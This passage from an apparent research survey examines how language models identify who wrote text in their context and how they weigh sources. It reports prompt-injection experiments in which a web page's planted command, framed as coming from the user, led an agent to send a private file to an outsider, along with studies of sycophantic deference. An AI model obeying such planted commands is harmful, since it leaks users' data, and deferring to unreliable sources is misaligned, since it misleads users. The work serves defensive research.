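A model can also resist an attack without identifying its source, by recognising wording typical of attacks. To find out whether a trained model relies on the source or the wording, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, wrote system prompts that told a model to refuse certain requests, then added a sentence cancelling the restriction. The model should ignore this sentence in the user's message but follow it in the system prompt, where it comes from the operator, who is entitled to cancel the restriction.

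GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the instruction hierarchy, where the system prompt outranks the user. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. It had become less sensitive to the source, but a benchmark that places attacks only in user messages would still show near-perfect security.

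In terms of the formula, this model had learned that an attacker is likely to use certain words, and it gave the tag almost no weight. Such a model is vulnerable to outdated statistics, because an attacker who changes the wording removes the evidence it relies on.

Wang and colleagues next tried to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct the roles without showing it any attacks. They used about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's message could be read as either data or an instruction. In one, the system prompt asked the model to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user's message was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct output was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. Every user message in this set-up is data, so treating one as an instruction is always an error. This removes the ambiguity in Zverev and colleagues' scores.

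After training, the model resisted 90% of one set of unfamiliar attacks, up from 10%, but only 33% of two others, up from 4%. When Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs hardly changed. The model had therefore learned to follow certain kinds of task rather than a particular role. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance on those two sets to 96% and 72%.

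The retrained model had learned another shortcut, which was to treat text near the start of the context as the operator's and all later text alike. It resisted attacks well when the system prompt opened with the main instruction, but much less well when a few general remarks came first. On a simplified test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions. Blank filler had a similar effect, and so did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position.

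Wang and colleagues could weaken this shortcut with more examples, but they expected other shortcuts to replace it. They argue that ordinary tags are too weak a signal compared with other regularities in training data. Their remedy strengthens the tag by changing the position numbers.

### Role probes

A model's outputs alone cannot show whether it misidentified the source of a passage or identified the source correctly and obeyed it anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They trained role probes, simple classifiers that predict a token's role from its activations.

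To train a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. The copies have the same words, so only the tag can explain a difference in their activations. They discarded the activations of the tags themselves, and padded some passages so that the probe could not infer a token's role from its position. Training on real conversations would not work, because user text differs from tool text in style as well as in tag, and the probe could learn either.

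The probe assigns each token a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness". They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not in its training data.

In one conversation about growing tomatoes, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, averaged 85% on the probe for reasoning, which had learned to detect the effect of a tag. The average was 83% after every tag was removed. It was 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, and the reasoning's Userness was only 2%. The probe therefore responded to the style of the reasoning about as strongly when the tag was missing or wrong as when it was correct.

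Ye and colleagues then tested the case that matters for agents by measuring users' words from 200 real conversations in four open-weight models, once inside user tags and once inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Toolness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
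| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in the third column stays between 76% and 88%, whereas it would be close to zero if the tag alone determined the inferred source. Changing the tag does lower the rough odds of user to tool, calculated as Userness divided by Toolness, by a factor of 2.8 in gpt-oss-120b, 3.8 in Nemotron-3-Nano and 5.3 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The factor is much larger for gpt-oss-20b, but rounding makes it impossible to calculate. A factor of three to five is weak evidence, which a short stretch of suggestive wording could outweigh.

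These percentages are the probe's outputs, not the model's own estimates of who is speaking. The probe was trained on neutral web text, so it has to extrapolate when applied to conversations, and a classifier of this kind can be very confident about inputs unlike any in its training data. The results do show that tags and style move the activations in a shared direction. A different test is needed to determine whether the model uses that direction in selecting whose instructions to follow.

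### Userness and compliance in 1,000 agent trials

Ye and colleagues looked for a link between Userness and behaviour by running gpt-oss-20b as an agent that had to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same planted command to send a private file to an outsider, framed in one of 212 ways, many of which made some claim about the command's source. The researchers then measured the Userness of the command's tokens, leaving out the frame and the rest of the page.

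In 1,000 trials grouped by Userness, the agent complied 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Merely claiming in the text that the command came from the user evidently shifted the activations in the same direction as a real tag.

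Ye and colleagues tested whether those frames simply make better attacks, with Userness rising alongside for unrelated reasons. In a regression that controlled for the role each frame claimed, Userness still predicted compliance, with a coefficient of 6.0 and a standard error of 1.3. Between frames that claim the same source, an increase of ten percentage points in Userness goes with odds of compliance about 1.8 times as high.

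In a separate test, six OpenAI models complied with harmful requests in 61% of attempts on average when passages imitated a more trusted role, compared with 10% when the passages were reworded to remove the imitation but keep the content.

### Position and system text

Position affects the probes' readings much as it affected Wang and colleagues' models. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. The probes' reading for the system role was close to 100% for the untagged text at the beginning, declined from there, and averaged 5% for the tagged system prompt. If gpt-oss-20b relied on tags, the reading should have risen sharply at that prompt.

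The formula can account for this result with one more factor, p(position | source). System prompts come first in nearly all training conversations, so position predicts them almost perfectly. An attacker gains little from this cue directly, because tool outputs arrive late in the context. But the cue can hurt the operator, because the model may no longer attribute the later parts of a long system prompt to the operator. Ye and colleagues found that the balance between the system and user readings partly predicted whether a user's instruction would override a conflicting one from the operator. Its AUC was 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for token count alone.

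### Does role confusion cause compliance?

Ye and colleagues call these misattributions role confusion and argue that it causes prompt injection to succeed. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated much of the work on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and 16 harmful requests. His results pointed in the same direction, but he questioned the causal claim because the probe might measure something that accompanies compliance without producing it.

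Mogford left the text unchanged and steered the model's activations along the probe's direction for reasoning. The probe's reading changed a lot, but compliance barely changed. He first took this as evidence against Ye and colleagues, then withdrew that conclusion after running a control. The control used a vector built to change compliance, the difference between the activations of successful and refused attempts. Steering towards compliance changed the number of successes from four in 16 to three, and steering towards refusal changed it from 12 to 10. Since steering barely changed behaviour even with this vector, the first result could not show that the role direction is irrelevant.

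He next replaced the activations of imitating passages with those of their plain rewordings. Successes fell from 12 to 4, but random changes of the same size had the same effect. He regards the question as unresolved, though two other findings made him lean towards the view that what the probe measures correlates with success without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the two versions lay outside the directions that the probe uses, and within either version the probe no longer predicted which attempts would succeed.

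Replying to Mogford, charlescye agreed that the probe's direction measures the model's role feature and does not drive behaviour. He added that his early steering results had not been robust. He based his causal argument on the agent trials, which he compared to instrumental variables, a method economists use when they cannot manipulate a cause directly. In these trials, the command stayed fixed and only its frame varied. Userness was measured before any compliance, so compliance could not have caused it. A hidden common cause of Userness and compliance would have to vary with real tags when the words are fixed, respond to false claims about the source, and affect compliance. He argued that anything that did all three would be the model's representation of role or a part of it. He conceded that the imitation experiment is harder to interpret, because rewording a passage changes many things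 at once.

The argument treats frames as an instrumental variable, which works only if they affect the outcome solely through Userness. But a frame could raise Userness and separately make the command more noticeable or less like the attacks that the model has learned to refuse. This would produce the same correlation with no hidden common cause. The regression makes this less likely, but it controls only for the role that a frame claims.

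In July 2026, a steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b came closer to a direct test. The experimenters put the same command in two frames, one attributing it to the user and one to a tool, and took the difference in the command's average activations between the two frames. They added this vector at layer 11 while the model read the command in the tool frame. Compliance rose from almost zero to nearly 80% as the steering grew stronger. Subtracting the vector from the command in the user frame reduced compliance to almost zero. Random vectors did not produce the same rise. The experimenters ran 50 trials at each steering strength, and 20 for the comparison with random vectors.

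With 50 trials, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the effect is far too large to be chance. This is good evidence that activations at the command's tokens influence compliance, and that the influential part differs between the two frames. It does not show that this part represents only role, because the vector contains every average difference between the frames. A vector from two frames that claim the same source but differ in how often they succeed would help separate role from the other differences. The experiment also used only one model and did not test imitated reasoning, the case where Mogford's steering had failed.

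### How far the findings reach

The probe results come from four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The agent trials, the test of position and both sets of steering experiments used only the smallest, gpt-oss-20b. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained similar probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model and used the probes' system reading of untrusted text to detect injections. The AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, which is above chance but too low for dependable detection. That test was exploratory, and its untrusted text was in user messages, not tool outputs.

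Probes need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot use them on the closed models that run many commercial agents. Attack success rates on those models are easier to measure but do not show how the models identify sources. A low rate could mean that a model has learned to rely on tags, or that its developer has trained it on more kinds of attack. charlescye suspects, from anecdotal evidence, that heavy adversarial training makes models give less weight to their own reasoning and to roles in general. If he is right, a model could become harder to attack without becoming better at identifying who wrote a passage.

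## Whether language models weigh claims by the source's reliability

A Bayesian account requires a model to identify who made a claim and to give the claim the right weight. Researchers can test the weighting separately by naming the source explicitly, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A more reliable source should then shift the model's log-odds further than a less reliable one. The size of the shift should also equal the report's log-likelihood ratio, and a model that ranks sources correctly can still get this size badly wrong.

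### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues measured how much a hint shifted the answers of three small open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 2B from Alibaba, Gemma 4 E2B from Google and SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face. They took four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". For each model, they chose 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer, regardless of whether the suggestion was correct. Across these pairs, the model's probability for the suggested answer without a hint was spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1. The models reasoned before answering, so the researchers ran each prompt 200 or 500 times and counted the final answers.

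A dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 2.40 on average in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, while a professor's opinion raised them by 3.86 and 3.42. A friend's opinion had almost the same effect as the dog's. By the four-option formula, 3r/(1 − r), Qwen's responses would suit a dog that is right 79% of the time and a professor who is right 94% of the time. For Gemma, the figures are 73% and 91%.

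The average shift hardly depended on what the model thought beforehand, as long as its initial probability was between 10% and 90%. A shift of 2.4 multiplies the odds by 11, which takes an answer from 10% to 55%, or from 50% to 92%. The hint also left the relative probabilities of the other three answers nearly unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe this pattern as an exponential tilt. If source s suggests answer i to question q, then

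p(j | q, hint) ∝ p(j | q) × exp(Δ) if j = i, and p(j | q) otherwise

with Δ = α_s + η(q, i)

The source strength α_s is the same for every question. The susceptibility η(q, i) depends on the question and the suggested answer, but not on the source. Fitting a separate tilt to each case removed 95 to 99% of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hinted and unhinted distributions. Using the same η(q, i) for all three sources removed 93 to 98%.

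For a source whose errors are random, Bayes' rule gives an update of the same form, but the shift is the same on every question. In these models, the shift varied widely between questions, and much of the variation was common to all sources. The shifts caused by the dog and the friend were correlated across questions at 0.78 to 0.89, and responses to two sources greatly improved predictions of the response to the third. Expertise could explain why a professor has more influence on some questions than on others, but not why a dog has more influence on the same ones. Models are evidently easier to push towards some answers than others, regardless of the source.

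### Stated accuracy against the Bayesian benchmark

No one knows how much weight a model should give an unnamed professor's claim, so to get a benchmark, Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma that an independent predictor was right a stated percentage of the time and otherwise chose a wrong option at random. They tested nine percentages on 200 pairs per model. For seven of these percentages, the table compares the models' shift in log-odds with the correct shift, log(3r/(1 − r)), where r is the predictor's stated accuracy as a fraction.

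| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

When the predictor was right only as often as chance, its hint multiplied the odds of the model choosing the hinted answer by about 15 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma. When the predictor was never right, Qwen still chose the hinted answer 79% of the time, up from 49% without the hint, and Gemma chose it 73% of the time.

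Qwen's shift is close to correct when the predictor is 95% accurate and much too large at lower accuracies. Gemma gives too much weight to poor predictors and too little to good ones. As accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct shift increases by 5.89, while Qwen's increases by 1.46 and Gemma's by only 0.40. Both models also shifted more for a predictor with 1% accuracy than for one with 5%, which is the reverse of the correct order.

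In another test, when the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. This counts against the explanation that a model becomes more likely to choose an answer merely because the prompt mentions it. Both models can move away from a mentioned answer, but they fail to when they have to work out from a percentage that they should.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a further requirement, that a reader should abandon an unreliable source once evidence contradicts it. A source reports the probability that a coin will land heads, and the prompt says that people have judged its past reports accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. Suppose the source reports 75%, and that a wrong report gives no information about the coin. An ideal reader would then start at 74% for the better source and 64% for the worse one. If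 only four of the next 16 tosses land heads, the reader should ignore the report almost completely and predict about 28% in both cases.

Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran locally, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the report and dropped it after contrary evidence. When they asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept the reported rate fixed, while the other five models gave the report as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses. When they asked instead for the probability of heads on the next toss, Llama revised the rate, and the weight fell by factors of 3 to 29 in the other models. The two questions have the same Bayesian answer, so these models do not appear to have one stable estimate of how much weight the report deserves.

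Newer and larger models at least respond to a source's reliability in the right direction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly, then had a source endorse a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%.

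This result shows that the sources are ranked sensibly but cannot show whether they are weighted correctly. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so a source with 20% accuracy is better than chance. If errors are random, the likelihood ratio is 2.25 for this source, 9 for the 50% source and 81 for the 90% source. A well-calibrated model should therefore shift its beliefs slightly toward even the 20% source's answer, and how often it should switch answers depends on its initial confidence.

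### Malicious sources, warnings and retrieved text

Agents encounter sources of doubtful honesty more often than sources of known accuracy. Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". A reader should ignore such a hint or treat it as evidence against the answer it suggests. The average shift was much smaller than with the dog as the source but still positive, at about 0.44 in both models, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. In their reasoning, the models sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

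Qwen was also more susceptible to the malicious source on questions where ordinary hints seemed to sway it. Guo and colleagues used its responses to ordinary hints to select the fifth of its questions with wrong suggestions that looked most susceptible. The malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 19 percentage points on these questions, compared with 6 points on questions chosen at random. An attacker could therefore use ordinary hints to find questions on which a model is susceptible, without testing a hostile message.

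In the test most like the supplier's web page, the professor's or dog's opinion appeared in an excerpt that the prompt described as coming from an external question-and-answer page. The warning said that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer.

| Model and source | Plain hint | In a retrieved excerpt | Excerpt with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor | 3.68 | 3.67 | 1.71 |
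| Qwen, dog | 2.23 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, professor | 3.03 | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | 1.91 | 3.18 | 1.63 |

Gemma gave more weight to the dog's opinion when it came from a web page. The warning reduced every shift by 1 to 2, but the smallest remaining shift still multiplied the odds by 2.7. So if the supplier's page says its service is excellent, such a warning may make models like these less likely to repeat the claim, but the claim may still influence the answer.

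Among the sources that Shapira and colleagues tested, the official return of a lookup tool influenced models particularly strongly. Most models shifted nearly as much when the user only said that the tool had returned the answer. Most of the effect appears to come from how the source is described, and little from the channel through which the text arrives. This fits the results of the role probes described earlier, in which a written claim about who was speaking shifted a model's activations much as a real tag did.

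Vague attribution has a weaker effect. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene, a statement about it and new information that made the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduced the information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The test covered 15 configurations, some of them the same model run in different ways. With the "learned" wording, the models' probabilities moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. The "someone said" wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations.

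For Qwen3-8B, on the same 120 items, the reduction for an anonymous report was 1.7 points out of 18.9 (about 9%) when Jhang ran the model locally and 3.8 out of 18.7 (about 20%) through a cloud service. Nobody has established how large the discount should be for these scenes, and Jhang makes no claim about it. Anonymous attribution also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction in the seven configurations that Jhang ran locally or through command-line tools.

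### Reward training as a possible origin

Developers often train models with a reward for good answers and a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose the reward is R whenever the model follows a hint, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best response to this training adds R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer, whoever gave the hint. This is also an exponential tilt, but it compares the model before and after training, with the hint present in both cases. The measured shift compares the trained model with and without the hint. Guo and colleagues connect the two with an identity:

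Δ = A + B − C

A is the untrained model's response to the hint, and B is the change that training makes to the hinted answer. C is the change that the same training makes, as a side effect, when there is no hint.

A test of the idea used a small transformer and 800 artificial questions. The network first learned to respond correctly to two sources. The weak source carried no information, so the correct shift was 0. The strong source was right about 47.5% of the time, which called for a shift of 1. The second phase rewarded the network equally for following either source, with R = 1 and β = 0.6. At the optimum, B would be 1/0.6 (about 1.7) for both sources.

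After 5,000 training steps, the weak source had a substantial influence even though it carried no information, but the strong source's influence remained larger. The average shift was nearly constant across intermediate initial probabilities, as in the language models. The side effect C also made some answers more susceptible than others to both sources. The two sources' shifts had a correlation of about 0.8 across answers, which fell to 0.32 when the researchers removed C's contribution.

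The experiment shows that rewarding a model for following hints could produce the observed pattern, but not that this happened to Qwen or Gemma, since their training details were unavailable. Guo and colleagues also chose the 5,000-step version because its curves resembled those of the language models. The mechanism explains only one of the two errors in the accuracy table. A constant added to every source would account for the positive shift at chance but would not change the differences between sources. Qwen's shift rises by only a quarter of the correct amount between 5% and 95%, so something else must be shrinking those differences.

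Training may teach models to defer to users by rewarding answers that please them, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and confirmed separately that the models understood the difference. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. Deference in these models therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the user will see the answer, although a habit formed by pleasing users in training could persist even when the user won't see it.

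Their other experiments suggest that deference to users is hard to remove selectively. They identified 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported this deference in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and set them to zero. The models deferred to users less and kept most of their general ability, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when the corrections were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search with new random samples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so deference to users and deference to reliable sources depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

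Commercial models show the same trade-off. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 would appear far more discerning on a test that used only false claims, but much of the difference is a general tendency not to change its answer.

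### Recognising the better source and using it

A model may ignore reliability because it cannot tell which source is more reliable, or because it can tell but does not use that knowledge. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) distinguished these explanations. In each scenario, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where an item is, and the prompt says how often each one's earlier reports proved correct. The researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and, in a fresh context, asked it to choose between the two reports. They then swapped the records, left everything else the same and measured how much the choices changed.

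| Model | Identifies the better record | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All eight models in the table almost always identified the more reliable observer, but four of them hardly used this information when choosing. Swapping the observers' records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 0.7 points, while changing only the order of the text changed them by 44 points. Five other, weaker models identified the better record less than 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues could measure the effect of swapping the records in four of these, and it was below nine points in each.

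Even GPT-6 Sol's perfect score reflects only which observer has the better record, not how much better it is. A reader who always sides with the better observer changes every choice when the records are swapped, whether they are 95% and 55% or 80% and 79%. Zhang and colleagues therefore set no correct answer for these disputes and measured only the change in choices.

Models do worse when they have to judge a source's reliability themselves. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure and asked again. The site's figure was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, as rated by a composite of existing assessments.

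Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites only about as often as chance would predict. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. They also changed their answers about as much when a claim would take them further from the truth as when it would bring them closer. However, a site with poor political coverage may still copy an official statistic correctly, so its overall rating may exaggerate how much a reader should discount such a claim.

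The claim that models order sources sensibly more often than they weigh them correctly holds reasonably well when the prompt makes the difference in credibility obvious, as with a professor and a dog. It fails for many models when they must apply a track record to a dispute, and for nearly all when they must recall how reliable a real website is. The evidence on weighing is also more limited than the evidence on ordering. Only Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared responses to stated reliability with a Bayesian reference, and one study used small models while the other used coin tosses.

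### Teaching models to use marks of reliability

Training can make a model favour text that carries a mark of reliability. In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on artificial statements, each tagged with a random string. One tag marked statements that agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and another marked statements that did not. In a later round of fine-tuning on new statements, the models made more use of those with the reliable tag, although the training text never explained the tags. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

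This learning about sources takes place in the weights. The tag affects how much a model absorbs from a document during training, but the result does not establish that the model would discount an unreliable passage in its context. The first phase of Guo and colleagues' artificial experiment comes closer, because their small transformer learned to weight two sources in its input by their reliability. In the second phase, further training with a reward that ignored reliability was enough to undo this and make the uninformative source persuasive.

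Most 2026 work on improving how models weigh sources changes the prompt. Zhang and colleagues restated the facts, organised them into a structured record and then added an explicit principle for weighing evidence. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, adding the principle to the record increased the effect of swapping the observers' histories by 39 and 47 percentage points. These models had the relevant knowledge but needed an instruction to apply it. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable gain. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source's reliability before updating, improved discernment. Both remedies depend on the model judging the source accurately, and whoever writes a dishonest web page will try to influence that judgment.

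### How far model size matters

Larger models are better at recognising reliability, but there is less evidence that they use it better. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 identified the better record in 19% of cases with 4 billion parameters, 87% with 9 billion and 99% with 27 billion. Swapping the records still had an effect of less than one point in the two larger versions. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that larger and newer models were better at favouring true claims, but not at favouring reliable sites. The newest models they tested were from the GPT-5 generation, which is now more than a year old.

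Li and colleagues found that across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a written record of 64 coin tosses had the influence of only 20 to 53 tosses, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models wrote out the counts and added the new tosses before answering, the record had the influence of 58 to 67 tosses. Reasoning seems to help when the model turns the evidence into numbers and calculates with them. Reasoning alone is not enough, since the small models that trusted a predictor with 0% accuracy also reasoned before answering.

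GPT-6 Sol responded fully to track records, which suggests that some recent models are much better at ranking sources by reliability, though its developer's training methods may matter as much as its size. Whether such models also give each source the right weight is unknown. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters because running hundreds of long answers per question on large models would have cost too much. The closest test on frontier models is by Shapira and colleagues, who tried three accuracy levels. They recorded how often a model switched answers but had no benchmark for how far its probabilities should have moved.

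## Copied reports, summaries and the agent's own output

A reader who gives every source the right weight will still overestimate the evidence if they count one report several times. Suppose a customer writes that the supplier's deliveries arrive on time. The supplier quotes the customer on its page, a trade magazine repeats the quotation, and the agent saves the magazine's claim in its memory. A later context may contain all four passages. They have different authors and perhaps different role tags, but only the customer observed a delivery.

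To count the separate observations behind a set of passages, the reader needs a graph that links each passage to the passages it came from, so that the links can be traced back. A label on each passage is not enough, because it records only one step of the passage's history.

### Evidence roots

Huang and colleagues work with graphs of this kind. They call one distinct observation an *evidence root*. A report can introduce a root, inherit roots from the reports it cites, or do both. For a transcript T, E(T) is the set of relevant roots that its reports carry, so each root counts once. Two transcripts are provenance-equivalent if they carry the same roots:

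T ~ T′ if and only if E(T) = E(T′)

For a yes-or-no question, the correct log-odds are

t(T) = prior log-odds + Σ log LR(all roots from source s)

where the sum runs over the sources. Reports affect t(T) only through their roots. A relay, which passes on existing roots and adds none, therefore leaves t(T) unchanged. A new root shifts it by the same amount however many relays came before.

In one of their prompts, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior probability is 65%. Ava, who has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, reports that it is open. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 9/3, or 3, by the Beta formula for track records. Suppose three colleagues read her report and repeat it without checking the valve.

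| How the reader counts the four reports | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement and three relays (correct) | 3 | 85% |
| Four measurements by Ava | 33 | 98.4% |
| Four measurements by people with Ava's record | 81 | 99.3% |

The second row has a lower ratio than the third because all four measurements would depend on Ava's uncertain reliability. The three relays should not raise the probability above 85%, but a single new measurement by Ben, whose record of five correct and one incorrect also gives a ratio of 3, should raise it to 94%.

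### How models count copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether language models acting as judges mistake copies of a report for confirmation. The judges read false reports about invented people, so they had no background knowledge about them, and could answer "true", "unsure" or "false". Gemini Pro answered "true" 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded versions. Phi4 answered "true" 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three copies.

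An attacker can reword copies with almost no effort, which hides the clearest sign of copying. But the effect of rewording varied between models, and identical copies swayed Llama 3.2 more. The experimenters also tried adding a note that every report was a reprint of one wire story. The note made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2. With the note, Gemini Flash still accepted the claim 79% of the time with three copies, but only 20% with ten. The note had no effect on Gemini Flash when the wording differed.

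Counting every origin exactly once is also wrong in many cases, because dependence comes in degrees. Two journalists at the same briefing share its errors, but each can also mishear it separately. If the errors of k reports follow a normal distribution and every pair has correlation c, the reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1) × c]

independent ones. With c at 0.3, ten reports are worth 2.7, and no number of reports is worth more than 3.3.

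In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested models on cases between full independence and exact copying. Two sources each issued three reports, and each report was right with probability 0.65. The dependence δ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. The prompt disclosed all these numbers, so each of the 2,976 cases had an exact answer. The table compares the correct weight for three agreeing reports from one source with the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them, both in units of one independent report.

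| Dependence δ | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku gave three exact copies of a report almost as much weight as three separate reports, even though the prompt stated how the copies arose. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost perfectly at the two intermediate levels. Those two models reasoned before answering and Haiku did not, so the gap may come from reasoning as much as from other differences between the models.

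Shao and colleagues also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the errors were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and became less accurate because they discarded good evidence. Their answers had a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points relative to the correct probability. The same instruction hurt Haiku at δ = 0 and helped it at δ = 1. Counting each source once is therefore a good rule for copied reports but not for separate observations from the same source.

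### Training models to use a known lineage

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to respect evidence roots. Their method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), presents the same case in several versions and minimises

L = L_task + 4 × L_inv + 2 × L_update + L_order

L_task compares the model's answers with the exact posterior on seven of the versions. L_inv penalises any change in the model's log-odds when the added reports contain no new relevant evidence. L_update penalises a change of the wrong size when a new observation arrives, including after a series of relays. L_order penalises sensitivity to the order of the reports. The comparison models were trained on L_task alone.

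| Model and error, in log-odds | L_task alone | LQET | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, update on new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini, update on new evidence | 0.75 | 0.41 | 44% |
| Phi-4-mini, drift after eight relays | 1.11 | 0.12 | 89% |

A drift of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7 without any new evidence. In this test, each relay quoted the model's own previous answer, much as an agent's conclusions reappear in its later contexts. LQET also reduced drift by 71% for Qwen and 91% for Phi in a simulation where more confident answers led more people to repeat them to the model.

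A model could avoid drift by ignoring all new reports, so the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and outcome, where one relayed an earlier report and the other gave a new measurement. A model that distinguished them perfectly would score 1. The comparison models scored 0.03 and 0.07, while the LQET models scored 0.78 and 0.77. The training was less effective for unfamiliar priors and track records, where the update error fell by only 11 to 14%. LQET also used 13 versions of each case instead of seven, so some of the gain may come from training on more text.

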